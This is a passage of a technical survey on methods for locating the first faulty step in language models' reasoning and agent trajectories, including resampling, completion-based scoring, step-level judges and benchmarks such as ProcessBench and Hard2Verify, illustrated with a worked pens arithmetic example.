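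The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and the comparison probably understates what free resampling could do with better matching. Prefix resampling of the same responses at a temperature of 1 would be a more direct test, but the computation required would be a problem for longer responses. Wen and colleagues also tested two stronger models on difficult science questions, where responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, and left out graph-based sampling because it required too much computation. Adversarial perturbation ranked the first error in its top 10% in 32% and 36% of the two models' responses.

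### Regenerating only the next step

Disagreement after prefix resampling shows that the model is unreliable at that point, but the step it originally wrote may still be right. Wen and colleagues measured this for correct steps by defining the regeneration risk of step i as

risk(sᵢ) = Pr(new version of sᵢ is wrong | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ are correct).

For responses in which every step was correct but no more than 70% of separately sampled answers agreed, they regenerated a single sentence ten times and had GPT-5.6 judge the results. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step in the top 10% flagged by adversarial perturbation had an average risk of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the least likely token. So even when a step is correct in the original response, the model sometimes gets it wrong in about a third of regenerations. If the pens trace had given 81, one of the ten regenerated steps would still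 have given 71.

The opposite problem arises when the model has several good ways to continue. After 96, it might restate the question or point out that 15 is less than 96 before subtracting. Farquhar and colleagues rejected prefix resampling for biographies because the new sentences changed the subject. A calculation restricts the next step more than a biography does, but a detector must still distinguish contradictions from other valid steps. Wen and colleagues used a stronger model for this, so their procedure does not rely on consistency alone.

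*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cuts a solution partway through, regenerates the rest and checks whether the final answer stays the same, rather than comparing steps. Correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, so this check gives useful evidence about the answer without a reference solution, but a single cut cannot locate the error.

Prefix resampling can also repair a solution after another method has located the error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that deletes the faulty step and everything after it, then regenerates from the remaining steps. In the pens problem, this keeps 96 and discards 71. If the detector flagged step 3 instead, 71 would stay in the prompt, and most new continuations would divide it by 9 again.

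Wen and colleagues instead had GPT-5.6 examine the flagged steps and suggest corrections, which the original model used to revise its response. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama's accuracy was 33% with a single response and 43% with a majority vote among ten. GPT-5.6 then checked steps in the responses with low agreement. Checking the 10% of steps ranked highest by adversarial perturbation raised accuracy to 51%, while checking the 10% with the least likely tokens left it at 43%. Both methods reached 54% when GPT-5.6 checked the top 20%. Better localisation therefore helped most when GPT-5.6 checked fewer steps.

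### Completing the solution from each prefix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer continues from step i to the end N times, giving final answers a₁, …, a_N. If a* is the known correct answer, the step gets one of two scores:

- hard score: 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise
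- soft score: the share of the N answers that equal a*

They used eight completions per step, instead of expensive human annotation, to label training data for a process reward model. The model scores each step of a new solution without further sampling.

Completions have an advantage over matching steps because they do not have to follow the same route as a reference solution. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 160 human-labelled steps from grade-school problems in the GSM8K training set. Hard scores with four completions from Llama 2 13B were 85.0% accurate. Looking for the same step in reference solutions was 61.3% or 75.6% accurate, depending on the NLI model, and a rule that matched numbers was 75.0% accurate. Completers that had not seen these problems gave noticeably worse labels, so accuracy on new problems would probably be lower.

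The hard score became less accurate with more than about four completions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false positives, where a wrong step is marked correct because a completion recovers from it. If a model recovers 10% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. In the pens example, one of ten completions from step 2 corrects the slip and reaches 9, so the hard score marks step 2 as correct and puts the first error at step 3.

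Conversely, the hard score can mark a correct step as wrong when the rest of the problem is difficult. If only 10% of completions succeed, all eight will fail 43% of the time. The level of the soft score does not distinguish this case from a wrong step, because it is about 0.1 for both. A drop from one step to the next is more informative. In the pens trace, the soft score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at the error, whereas on a hard problem it may be low from the start.

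Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that completion estimates future success, whereas locating an error requires judging the current step. They trained step-level predictors on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the predictor named the right first error and the share of correct solutions in which it found no error. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition problems.

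| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Completion gave the best labels for easy problems and the worst for hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the predictor trained on completions passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on a model's judgements. This would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had been labelled as bad. A predictor trained on the original Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem. It passed 95.0% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the first errors.

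Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which completion and a model's judgement agreed on the error's location, which left about 40% of the data. Yet the predictor trained on completions was slightly better than the others at choosing the best of eight answers. Potential to reach the right answer seems to be a good guide for choosing between solutions, though not for finding the step that went wrong.

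Recovery matters more for models that check their own work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that later reflection can correct a wrong step, in which case completion labels the step as right. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the openings of wrong solutions so that they recover better from early mistakes. This training makes them better at solving problems but less suitable as completers for locating errors, unless the score accounts for how often they recover.

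However, models do not reliably recover from an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when the error had been located for them. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that an error in the first step can significantly reduce a model's performance. The success rate of completions can therefore fall sharply after an error, but no fixed rule for what counts as zero will suit every model.

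### Watching for changes in the final answer

A user checking a new solution usually has no known answer to compare with the completions, but can track how the distribution of final answers changes from one prefix to the next. In the pens example, about 90% of completions end in 9 before step 2 and about 90% end in 7.89 after it. This change shows that step 2 decided the outcome, but it does not show which answer is correct.

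Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token of a GPT-3.5 response. At each position, they considered up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of answers. A forking token is one where the choice of token leads to very different answers.

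One question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. The model's confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last, so a detector that used only the end of the response would have detected no uncertainty.

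However, an abrupt change is not always an error. In one grade-school mathematics problem, the change came at an opening bracket before an optional remark. The analysis found at least one change in 27% of responses to such problems, 32% of responses to questions that combine several facts, and none of the responses to a simple coin-flipping task. These percentages are rough, since each task had only 30 questions. They also describe how a model settles on an answer rather than how often it is wrong, because a change can lead to the right answer.

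Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found the same gap between influence and error in longer reasoning. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that included the sentence and 100 that replaced it. They kept only the replacements with a different meaning and measured how much the distribution of answers differed between the two sets.

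Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier result had more influence than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A sentence such as "Wait, I should check that" may change the outcome because it leads the model to correct an earlier error. Ranking steps by their effect on the answer would then flag the correction as well as the mistake. Checking whether each step made a correct answer more or less likely would help to separate them, but this requires a known answer or some other reason to trust one outcome over another.

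### Asking about a step on its own

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make mistakes in a long solution that they would not make in isolation. Two small models attempted 2,500 mathematics problems. For each wrong answer, a much larger model used the reference solution to find the first step that led the reasoning astray. If that step contained a factual or calculation error, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question for the original model to answer.

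Qwen3 4B Instruct answered 66.3% of the problems correctly. In 22.8% of all cases it made a factual or arithmetic error but answered the separate question correctly, and in 3.8% it got the separate question wrong as well. In the remaining 7.1%, the step contradicted the problem or earlier reasoning. The model therefore answered the separate question correctly for 86% of its factual and arithmetic errors. With a different large model as judge, the figure was 83%.

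Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled the model. A further experiment supports this view: adding irrelevant but distracting conditions to grade-school problems reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%. But a random slip would also tend to disappear when the model tried again. In the pens example, the model gets 81 when asked about 96 − 15 alone, but it also gets 81 in nine of ten attempts from the original prefix. Prefix resampling would control for such slips, since only errors that persist in context and disappear in isolation clearly point to the context.

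Separate questions also cannot detect a correct calculation that does not belong in the solution. If the model had added the 15 pens and written 96 + 15 = 111, the answer to "What is 96 + 15?" would also have been 111. Each step also needs its own self-contained question. Hu and colleagues used a larger model with access to the reference solution to write these questions, so their procedure diagnoses known errors and has not been tested as a detector.

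For training, they used a simpler score based on free resampling. The model writes eight solutions to a problem and then judges whether each of the other seven entails a given step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Solutions with a correct final answer have a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2. The step's consistency reward is

rᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the judgement from solution j and αⱼ is its weight. Suppose that the seven other solutions to the pens problem include five that go through 96, one that counts in boxes and one that repeats the slip. Step 1 scores 5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.2. Steps 2 and 3 both score −6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = −4.6, so the reward does not separate the slip from its consequence. The known answers keep a popular wrong solution from dominating the score, but do not solve the problem of dependent steps.

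Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model more strongly at inconsistent steps in bad solutions and at consistent steps in good ones. The difference is small, about 5% for a step whose score is one standard deviation from the average. Qwen3 4B Instruct averaged 66.0 across mathematics and factual questions, compared with 64.3 after the same training without step rewards. The share of problems with errors that disappeared in isolation fell from 22.8% in the untrained model to 16.9%. Hu and colleagues make only this comparison, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for much of the fall. The consistency checks and related work added over 40% to the training time.

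### The cost of checking 40 steps

The table compares the methods for a solution with 40 steps and ten samples at each point. It assumes that steps have similar lengths and that completed solutions also have 40 steps.

| Method | New samples | Steps of new text | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free resampling | 10 full solutions | 400 | A way to match steps between solutions |
| Prefix resampling of the next step | 400 single steps | 400 | A way to compare alternative steps |
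| Separate questions | 400 short answers | About 400 | 40 self-contained questions |
| Completion from every prefix | 390 completions | 7,800 | The correct final answer |
| Completion with binary search | 50 to 60 completions | 380 to 1,990 | The correct answer and reliable checks |

Free and prefix resampling generate the same amount of text, so the extra precision of prefix resampling can require fairly little extra computation. The model has to read an average of about 20 earlier steps for each new one, but software can store and reuse most of that computation. Completion from every prefix generates almost 20 times as much text because most of the samples continue for many steps. Adversarial perturbation generates no text, and in Wen and colleagues' timing test it added 0.28 seconds to a response that took 12.79 seconds to generate.

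Sampling completions from each step takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* reports about 23,040 hours of A100 GPU time for eight completions at each of nearly a million steps. At that rate, ten completions for each of 40 steps would take roughly 70 minutes on one GPU. Sampling at every token takes even more computation, and Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response.

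Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used binary search to reduce the number of completions needed. They first sample completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If at least one reaches the correct answer, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. Otherwise, they search the first half. With 40 steps, this takes five or six checks. For M steps and k completions per check, the number of completions grows with k log M instead of kM. Early errors take the most computation to find, because nearly every completion has to rewrite most of the solution.

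With the same amount of compute, Luo and colleagues' full method produced 75 times as many labels as checking every step. The gain comes partly from binary search and partly from storing completions and reusing them in later searches. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises methods that draw a fixed number of samples for every step, since some steps need far fewer than others. Under Luo and colleagues' rule, for example, a check could stop as soon as one completion succeeds.

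Binary search works only if every prefix before the error leads to at least one success and every prefix that includes the error leads to none. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and leave out questions that are too easy or too hard for the model to reduce violations of it. A mistake in one check sends the search into the wrong half, and later checks cannot undo it. If each of six checks is independently right 90% of the time, the search finds the correct step only about 53% of the time.

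The assumption fails for the pens trace because one of the ten completions from step 2 recovers. The search would accept the first two steps and identify step 3 as the first wrong step. Requiring at least three successes out of ten would fix this case, but it would also reject correct prefixes in problems that the model rarely solves.

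## Asking a model to judge its reasoning step by step

A model can also judge each step directly, much as it judges a whole answer in P(True). The judge can be the model that wrote the solution or a different one. This method needs neither a second solution nor a known final answer. However, whether a step is correct depends on the steps before it, so the prompt writer has to decide what to show the judge and what counts as a mistake.

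### Turning P(True) into a step score

In the pens problem, the model's steps were 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 71 and 71 / 9 = 7.89, so the first error is in step 2. A step-level prompt for P(True) might look like this:

```
Problem: A teacher has 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 15 pens
and shares the rest equally among 9 pupils. How many does each get?
Step 1: 12 × 8 = 96
Step 2: 96 − 15 = 71
Is step 2:
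 (A) True
 (B) False
Step 2 is:
```

The software reads the probabilities of the two options and repeats the call for every step. The score of step t is pₜ = 1 − P(True), so a higher score means a more suspect step.

From step 3 onwards, the word "true" is ambiguous. The calculation 71 / 9 = 7.89 is correct, but 7.89 is the wrong answer to the problem, because each pupil should get 9 pens. It is clearer to ask whether the step introduces a new error.

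| Step | Is the result true of the problem? | Does the step introduce a new error? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Yes | No |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | No | Yes |
| 71 / 9 = 7.89 | No | No |

Only the second question singles out step 2. To avoid this ambiguity, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks only for the earliest error.

The second question also produces scores that are easier to combine. Let qₜ be the probability that step t is correct if all the earlier steps are. The probability that the first error is at step t is then

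Pr(τ = t) = q₁ q₂ ⋯ qₜ₋₁ (1 − qₜ).

If the judge gives the three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95 of being correct, the probability that the first error occurs at each step is 0.02, 0.69 and 0.01, and the probability of no error is 0.28. A detector can pick the most probable location without a threshold.

This requires good calibration, because small errors in the step probabilities compound. A judge that gave 0.95 to every step of a correct 40-step trace would imply only a 13% chance that the trace was free of errors. Without worked examples, P(True) is usually too poorly calibrated for this. In Liu and colleagues' test on grade-school mathematics, it ranked the steps hardly better than chance.

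### What the judge sees

A judge that sees only the current step can catch 96 − 15 = 71, but it can't catch 96 + 15 = 111 when the problem calls for subtraction, because the arithmetic is correct. Asking a separate question about the step has the same limitation. Most methods therefore show the judge the problem and all the earlier steps. Another option is to show only the earlier results that the step relies on. This keeps a long solution from distracting the judge, but selecting those results usually takes another model call.

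*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. In the paper's method, a model first rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The judge then checks each block, assuming that any results the block uses are correct. This gave a better trade-off between finding wrong steps and avoiding false alarms than judging each original step, either alone or alongside the full solution.

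One proof shows why explicit premises can help. An early result established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later argument treated this result as the much stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The judge caught the difference when the early result was written out beside the later argument.

Showing a judge the later steps and the final answer can help or hurt. An answer of 7.89 pens per pupil strongly suggests an earlier mistake. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a visible chain of reasoning can mislead a judge. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions they collected for grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those for the hardest competition problems.

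### SelfCheck: doing the step again before judging it

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023), whose method is unrelated to SelfCheckGPT, starts from the finding that GPT-3.5 approved nearly every solution when asked directly to judge it. On one set of competition problems, it approved every solution, right or wrong.

They suggest three reasons. The judge has to understand the step, find the information it relies on and check it, all at once. Models' training text also contains less checking than problem-solving. And a model that made a mistake while solving may make the same mistake while checking. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a newer model, Qwen3 8B. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. The judge accepted this, and in such cases its explanation tended to repeat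 the faulty step without recalculating it.

SelfCheck divides the work into four separate calls to the model. For step 2 of the pens problem, they would go like this:

1. **Target extraction.** The model reads the problem and the steps so far, and describes in one sentence what the current step does: it subtracts the pens that the teacher gave away.
2. **Information collection.** The model picks out the parts of the problem and the earlier steps that the current step directly relies on. These are the total of 96 and the sentence about the 15 pens.
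3. **Step regeneration.** Using only the target and this information, the model does the step again without seeing the original. It gets 81.
4. **Result comparison.** The model decides whether the new result supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it. Here 81 contradicts 71.

For step 3 of the solution, the collected information would be 71 pens and 9 pupils. The model would get 7.89 again and the step would pass, so SelfCheck would flag only the first error. The method resembles prefix resampling, but the target keeps the new step on the same task as the original.

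The target can also include the original step's mistake. If the original step had added the 15 pens, the extracted target would probably be to add them, and the regenerated step would also give 111. SelfCheck therefore seems better suited to finding errors in how a step is carried out than errors in the choice of step.

To score the whole solution, Miao and colleagues count the contradictions, C, and the unrelated results, U. The confidence score is

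w = 2 / (1 + e^(C + 0.3U)).

With no failed checks, w is 1. One contradiction lowers it to 0.54, and one unrelated result lowers it to 0.85. Supported steps don't change w, because shorter solutions are expected to be more reliable than longer ones. A long solution can therefore get a low score without any contradictions. For example, ten unrelated results lower w to 0.09.

The SelfCheck paper compares its method with simpler prompts on 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions, using GPT-3.5 both to solve the questions and to check the solutions. Accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

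| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole solution | 55.0% |
| One prompt for each step | 57.2% |
| Selected information, then a direct search for errors | 63.1% |
| The same, with one worked example | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

Going step by step added only about two points. Selecting the relevant information added another six, although that prompt also listed the kinds of error to look for. Regenerating the step scored two to four points higher than searching directly for errors, but with only 100 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

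SelfCheck also helped choose between solutions. With two solutions per question, weighting them by w raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions from 59.2% to 64.6%. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to grade-school problems, accuracy did not improve (86.9% against 87.1%), but having the weaker GPT-3.5 check them raised it to 88.1%. Miao and colleagues suggest that two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. All these figures are for whole solutions, so they do not show how often the step SelfCheck flagged was the incorrect one.

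### Finding the mistake and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether models can locate mistakes in reasoning. It used 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing a sequence of brackets. The mistakes were easy for people to spot. On the four tasks that people labelled, annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was.

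The experiments used three kinds of prompt. The first showed the judge the whole trace and asked for the number of the first wrong step. The second showed the trace only up to the current step and asked whether that step was correct, and the first "No" was taken as the location of the error. The third did the same but had the judge reason before each verdict. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with the three prompts in that order.

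| Task | Average steps | Traces without a mistake | Traces with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 53%, 47%, 27% | 42%, 42%, 45% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 83%, 83%, 80% | 59%, 63%, 92% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 100%, 100%, 0% | 39%, 67%, 11% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 88%, 82%, 59% | 28%, 39%, 31% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 98%, 79%, 14% | 7%, 41%, 44% |

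Judging step by step found more mistakes on most tasks, but it also produced more false alarms. Adding reasoning helped greatly with swapped objects but did badly on logical deduction. The percentages for traces without a mistake are rough, since logical deduction had only six such traces. Across all traces, GPT-4 did best with the plain step-by-step prompt, at 52.9%.

PaLM 2 was much better at fixing mistakes when given their location. Tyen and colleagues removed the first wrong step, had the model write a different one and let it finish the solution. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when they picked the location at random.

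They also simulated detectors of different accuracy. On most tasks, the gain on wrong answers exceeded the loss on right ones once the detector was correct about 60% to 70% of the time. But these gains and losses are rates within each group, so the overall effect also depends on how many answers were right or wrong to begin with. They estimate that even with the true error locations, the method would lower accuracy on the swapped objects task from 99% to 92.8%, because a model that accurate has few wrong answers to fix.

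### Reasoning models on harder proofs

Zheng and colleagues made the task harder with 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Mathematicians marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one, and at least three had to agree. The team discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement, so the remaining errors may be clearer than usual. On the F1 score that Zhang and colleagues also used, which rewards both locating errors and accepting correct solutions, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

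Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, for stronger models. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems, most of which require a proof. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake, so the labels correspond to the first of the two questions in the pens example. The first error is the first step marked incorrect.

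Some judges that did well on the older test did very badly on this one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked to name the first wrong step. A judge that reported an error half the time and then picked one of about nine steps at random would score only about 10, so the score of 50 that Pandit and colleagues treat as random guessing is too high for this task.

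Asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "incorrect" raised GPT-5's score to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered the scores of several weaker models. The published scores are averages of two accuracies, and solving for those accuracies gives the following shares for the every-step prompt:

| Judge | Faulty solutions with any step flagged | Faulty solutions with the right first error | Correct solutions passed |
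|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 51% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 51% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 24% | 98% |

Gemini detected an error in 91% of faulty solutions but located it in only 51%. When it detected an error but did not locate it, the first step it flagged was either a correct step before the error or a later step that inherited the error.

Having the model reason more before each verdict helped more than taking a majority vote over repeated attempts. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 on labelling individual steps, compared with 61.5 at low effort. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort attempts was hardly better than a single attempt.

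Model judges still missed many errors in research mathematics in 2026. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors, even when the flags from eight runs were combined. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With a direct prompt, a single run found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right. With the proof rewritten as blocks, it found 66%, and 77% of its objections were right. The gain of about three errors is too small to be conclusive.

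In this last test, a judge had to identify what was wrong as well as where. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also requires the explanation and location to match an expert's. Its best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1, and the main weakness was accepting invalid proofs. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

### The cost of stopping at the first alarm

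Many step-level detectors report the first step that looks wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, selects the first step whose predicted probability of being correct is below 0.5. A false alarm on any correct step before the error makes this rule report the wrong step, and this becomes more likely as the number of those steps grows.

Suppose the judge flags a correct step with probability f (the false-alarm rate) and a wrong step with probability h (the hit rate), and that its verdicts are independent. To locate an error at step k exactly, it must pass all k − 1 earlier steps and then flag step k. The probability of this is

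(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ h.

With f = 0.05 and h = 0.8, this is 0.72 for an error at step 3 but only 0.39 for an error at step 15. In the second case, the judge has a 51% chance of raising a false alarm before it reaches the error. For a correct trace of n steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 87% for 40 steps.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Error at step 3 located | Error at step 15 located | Correct 40-step trace flagged |
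|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 21% | 99% |
| 5% | 80% | 72% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 60% | 58% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.25% | 64% | 64% | 62% | 10% |

For late errors, reducing false alarms helps more than raising the hit rate. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05 and a hit rate of h = 0.8, the chance of locating an error at step 15 is 39%. A perfect hit rate would raise that chance to 49%, and halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 56%.

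The last row of the table assumes that a second, independent check must confirm each alarm, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% and the hit rate from 80% to 64%. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses this kind of check, in which an agent re-examines each flagged step and can withdraw the objection. The real gain would be smaller than in the table, because the same model is likely to repeat some of its false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues instead flag a step if any of eight runs flags it. This finds more errors, but if the runs were independent, it would raise a false-alarm rate of 5% to 34%.

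Tyen and colleagues attribute their judges' false alarms to the number of calls per trace, because each call is another chance to report a mistake. This can explain why GPT-4 accepted fewer correct bracket traces when it judged them step by step, but not the further fall from 79% to 14% when they added reasoning, since the number of verdicts stayed the same. For a trace of average length, the formula implies that the false-alarm rate per step rose from about 1% to 8%. With reasoning, the implied rate was 4% on swapped objects and 23% on arithmetic, so it also depends heavily on the task.

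The formula's weakest assumption is that a judge's verdicts on different steps are independent. The scores that Pandit and colleagues report imply that Gemini accepted about 88% of individual correct steps. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept only about a third of correct nine-step solutions, but it accepted 81% of the correct solutions. Its false alarms therefore seem to cluster, perhaps in solutions that also contain a real error or are badly explained. The formula can thus greatly overestimate how often a judge rejects a correct solution.

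Making a judge stricter usually helps it find more errors but also makes it pass fewer correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they adjusted the internal states of several judges uniformly to make them stricter or more lenient. Over-flagging also occurs outside mathematics. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 had to mark the parts of a response that the source documents did not support. It marked 71.1% of the unsupported text, but only 30.7% of the text it marked was unsupported.

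### Do models go easy on their own steps?

A model may rate its own reasoning too highly because it is biased towards its own text, or because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also prevents the model from detecting it. The mistakes may also be hard for any judge to detect. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which several judges assess the same solutions.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 chat and reasoning models judge whole solutions to problems from nine sets. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong solutions of their own or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

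The benefit of a judge is measured as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points. In the experiments, the gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families.

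This does not prove favouritism, because strong reasoning models often check their work while solving, and the mistakes that remain are ones the same model has already missed in a check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) gives clearer evidence of shared blind spots. Six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. They accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, whether the answers were correct or wrong. On average the preference was stronger for wrong answers, which general favouritism would not explain.

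Other tests found that authorship had little effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, models that judged their own answers behaved much like the same models acting as outside judges. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models showed little or no resistance to corrections to their own drafts when software could confirm that the corrections were right.

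Evidence on individual steps is scarcer. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably harder for any judge to find. The evidence therefore supports shared blind spots better than a model's preference for its own text, and a judge from a different model family is the safer choice.

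### How often spontaneous rechecks find anything

Reasoning models often go back over their work without a separate prompt. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using four models and four sets of mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of a trace. For Qwen3 8B, 40% to 58% of them rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach to the problem.

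About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The models also rechecked their work most often on the MATH500 problems, although these were easier than the AIME competition problems. The number of rechecks in a trace is therefore a poor sign of how likely the trace is to contain an error.

A low rate of corrections could mean that the rechecks miss errors or that there were few errors to find. If 10% of the rechecked results were wrong and the model caught all of them, 90% of its rechecks would still be confirmations. Measuring the hit rate, the share of errors that the rechecks catch, requires knowing how many of the confirmed results were wrong.

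Long and colleagues showed that many rechecks are unnecessary. They kept a record of past rechecks and whether each had found an error. When a model began a recheck that resembled ones that had rarely found anything, they inserted a short instruction to move on. This shortened the output by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

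## Finding the responsible step in an agent's trajectory

Unlike a chain of reasoning, an agent's record, usually called its trajectory, includes text that the model did not write. A typical step has a thought, in which the model plans or reasons; an action, such as a web search; and an observation, the result the tool returns. An observation can be false even if the agent copies it faithfully. Actions also affect later steps, since a badly worded search can return the wrong page, which the agent then works from.

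### The first error and the cause of failure

The tests on mathematical solutions looked for the first error. With agents, researchers often look for the step that caused the run to fail, which can be a different one. Suppose an agent has to find how much a museum's visitor numbers grew between 2022 and 2023:

1. It misspells the museum's name in a search, but the search engine returns the right report anyway.
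2. It copies the figures for 2021 and 2023 from the report.
3. It correctly calculates the growth between those two figures.

The first error is in step 1, but correcting the spelling would not change the answer. The responsible step is step 2.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step by a counterfactual. Let y(τ) be the final answer of trajectory τ, y* the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the trajectory that results from correcting step t and letting the agent continue. The responsible step is

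t* = min{t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*}.

This criterion identifies no step if the agent makes two independent mistakes that would each make the answer wrong, because correcting only one does not fix the answer. It is also hard to check because, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out, annotators have no known correct action to substitute and cannot rerun the agent. Liu and colleagues' annotators instead read the record and traced each error back to the step where it began.

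### The AgentHallu benchmark

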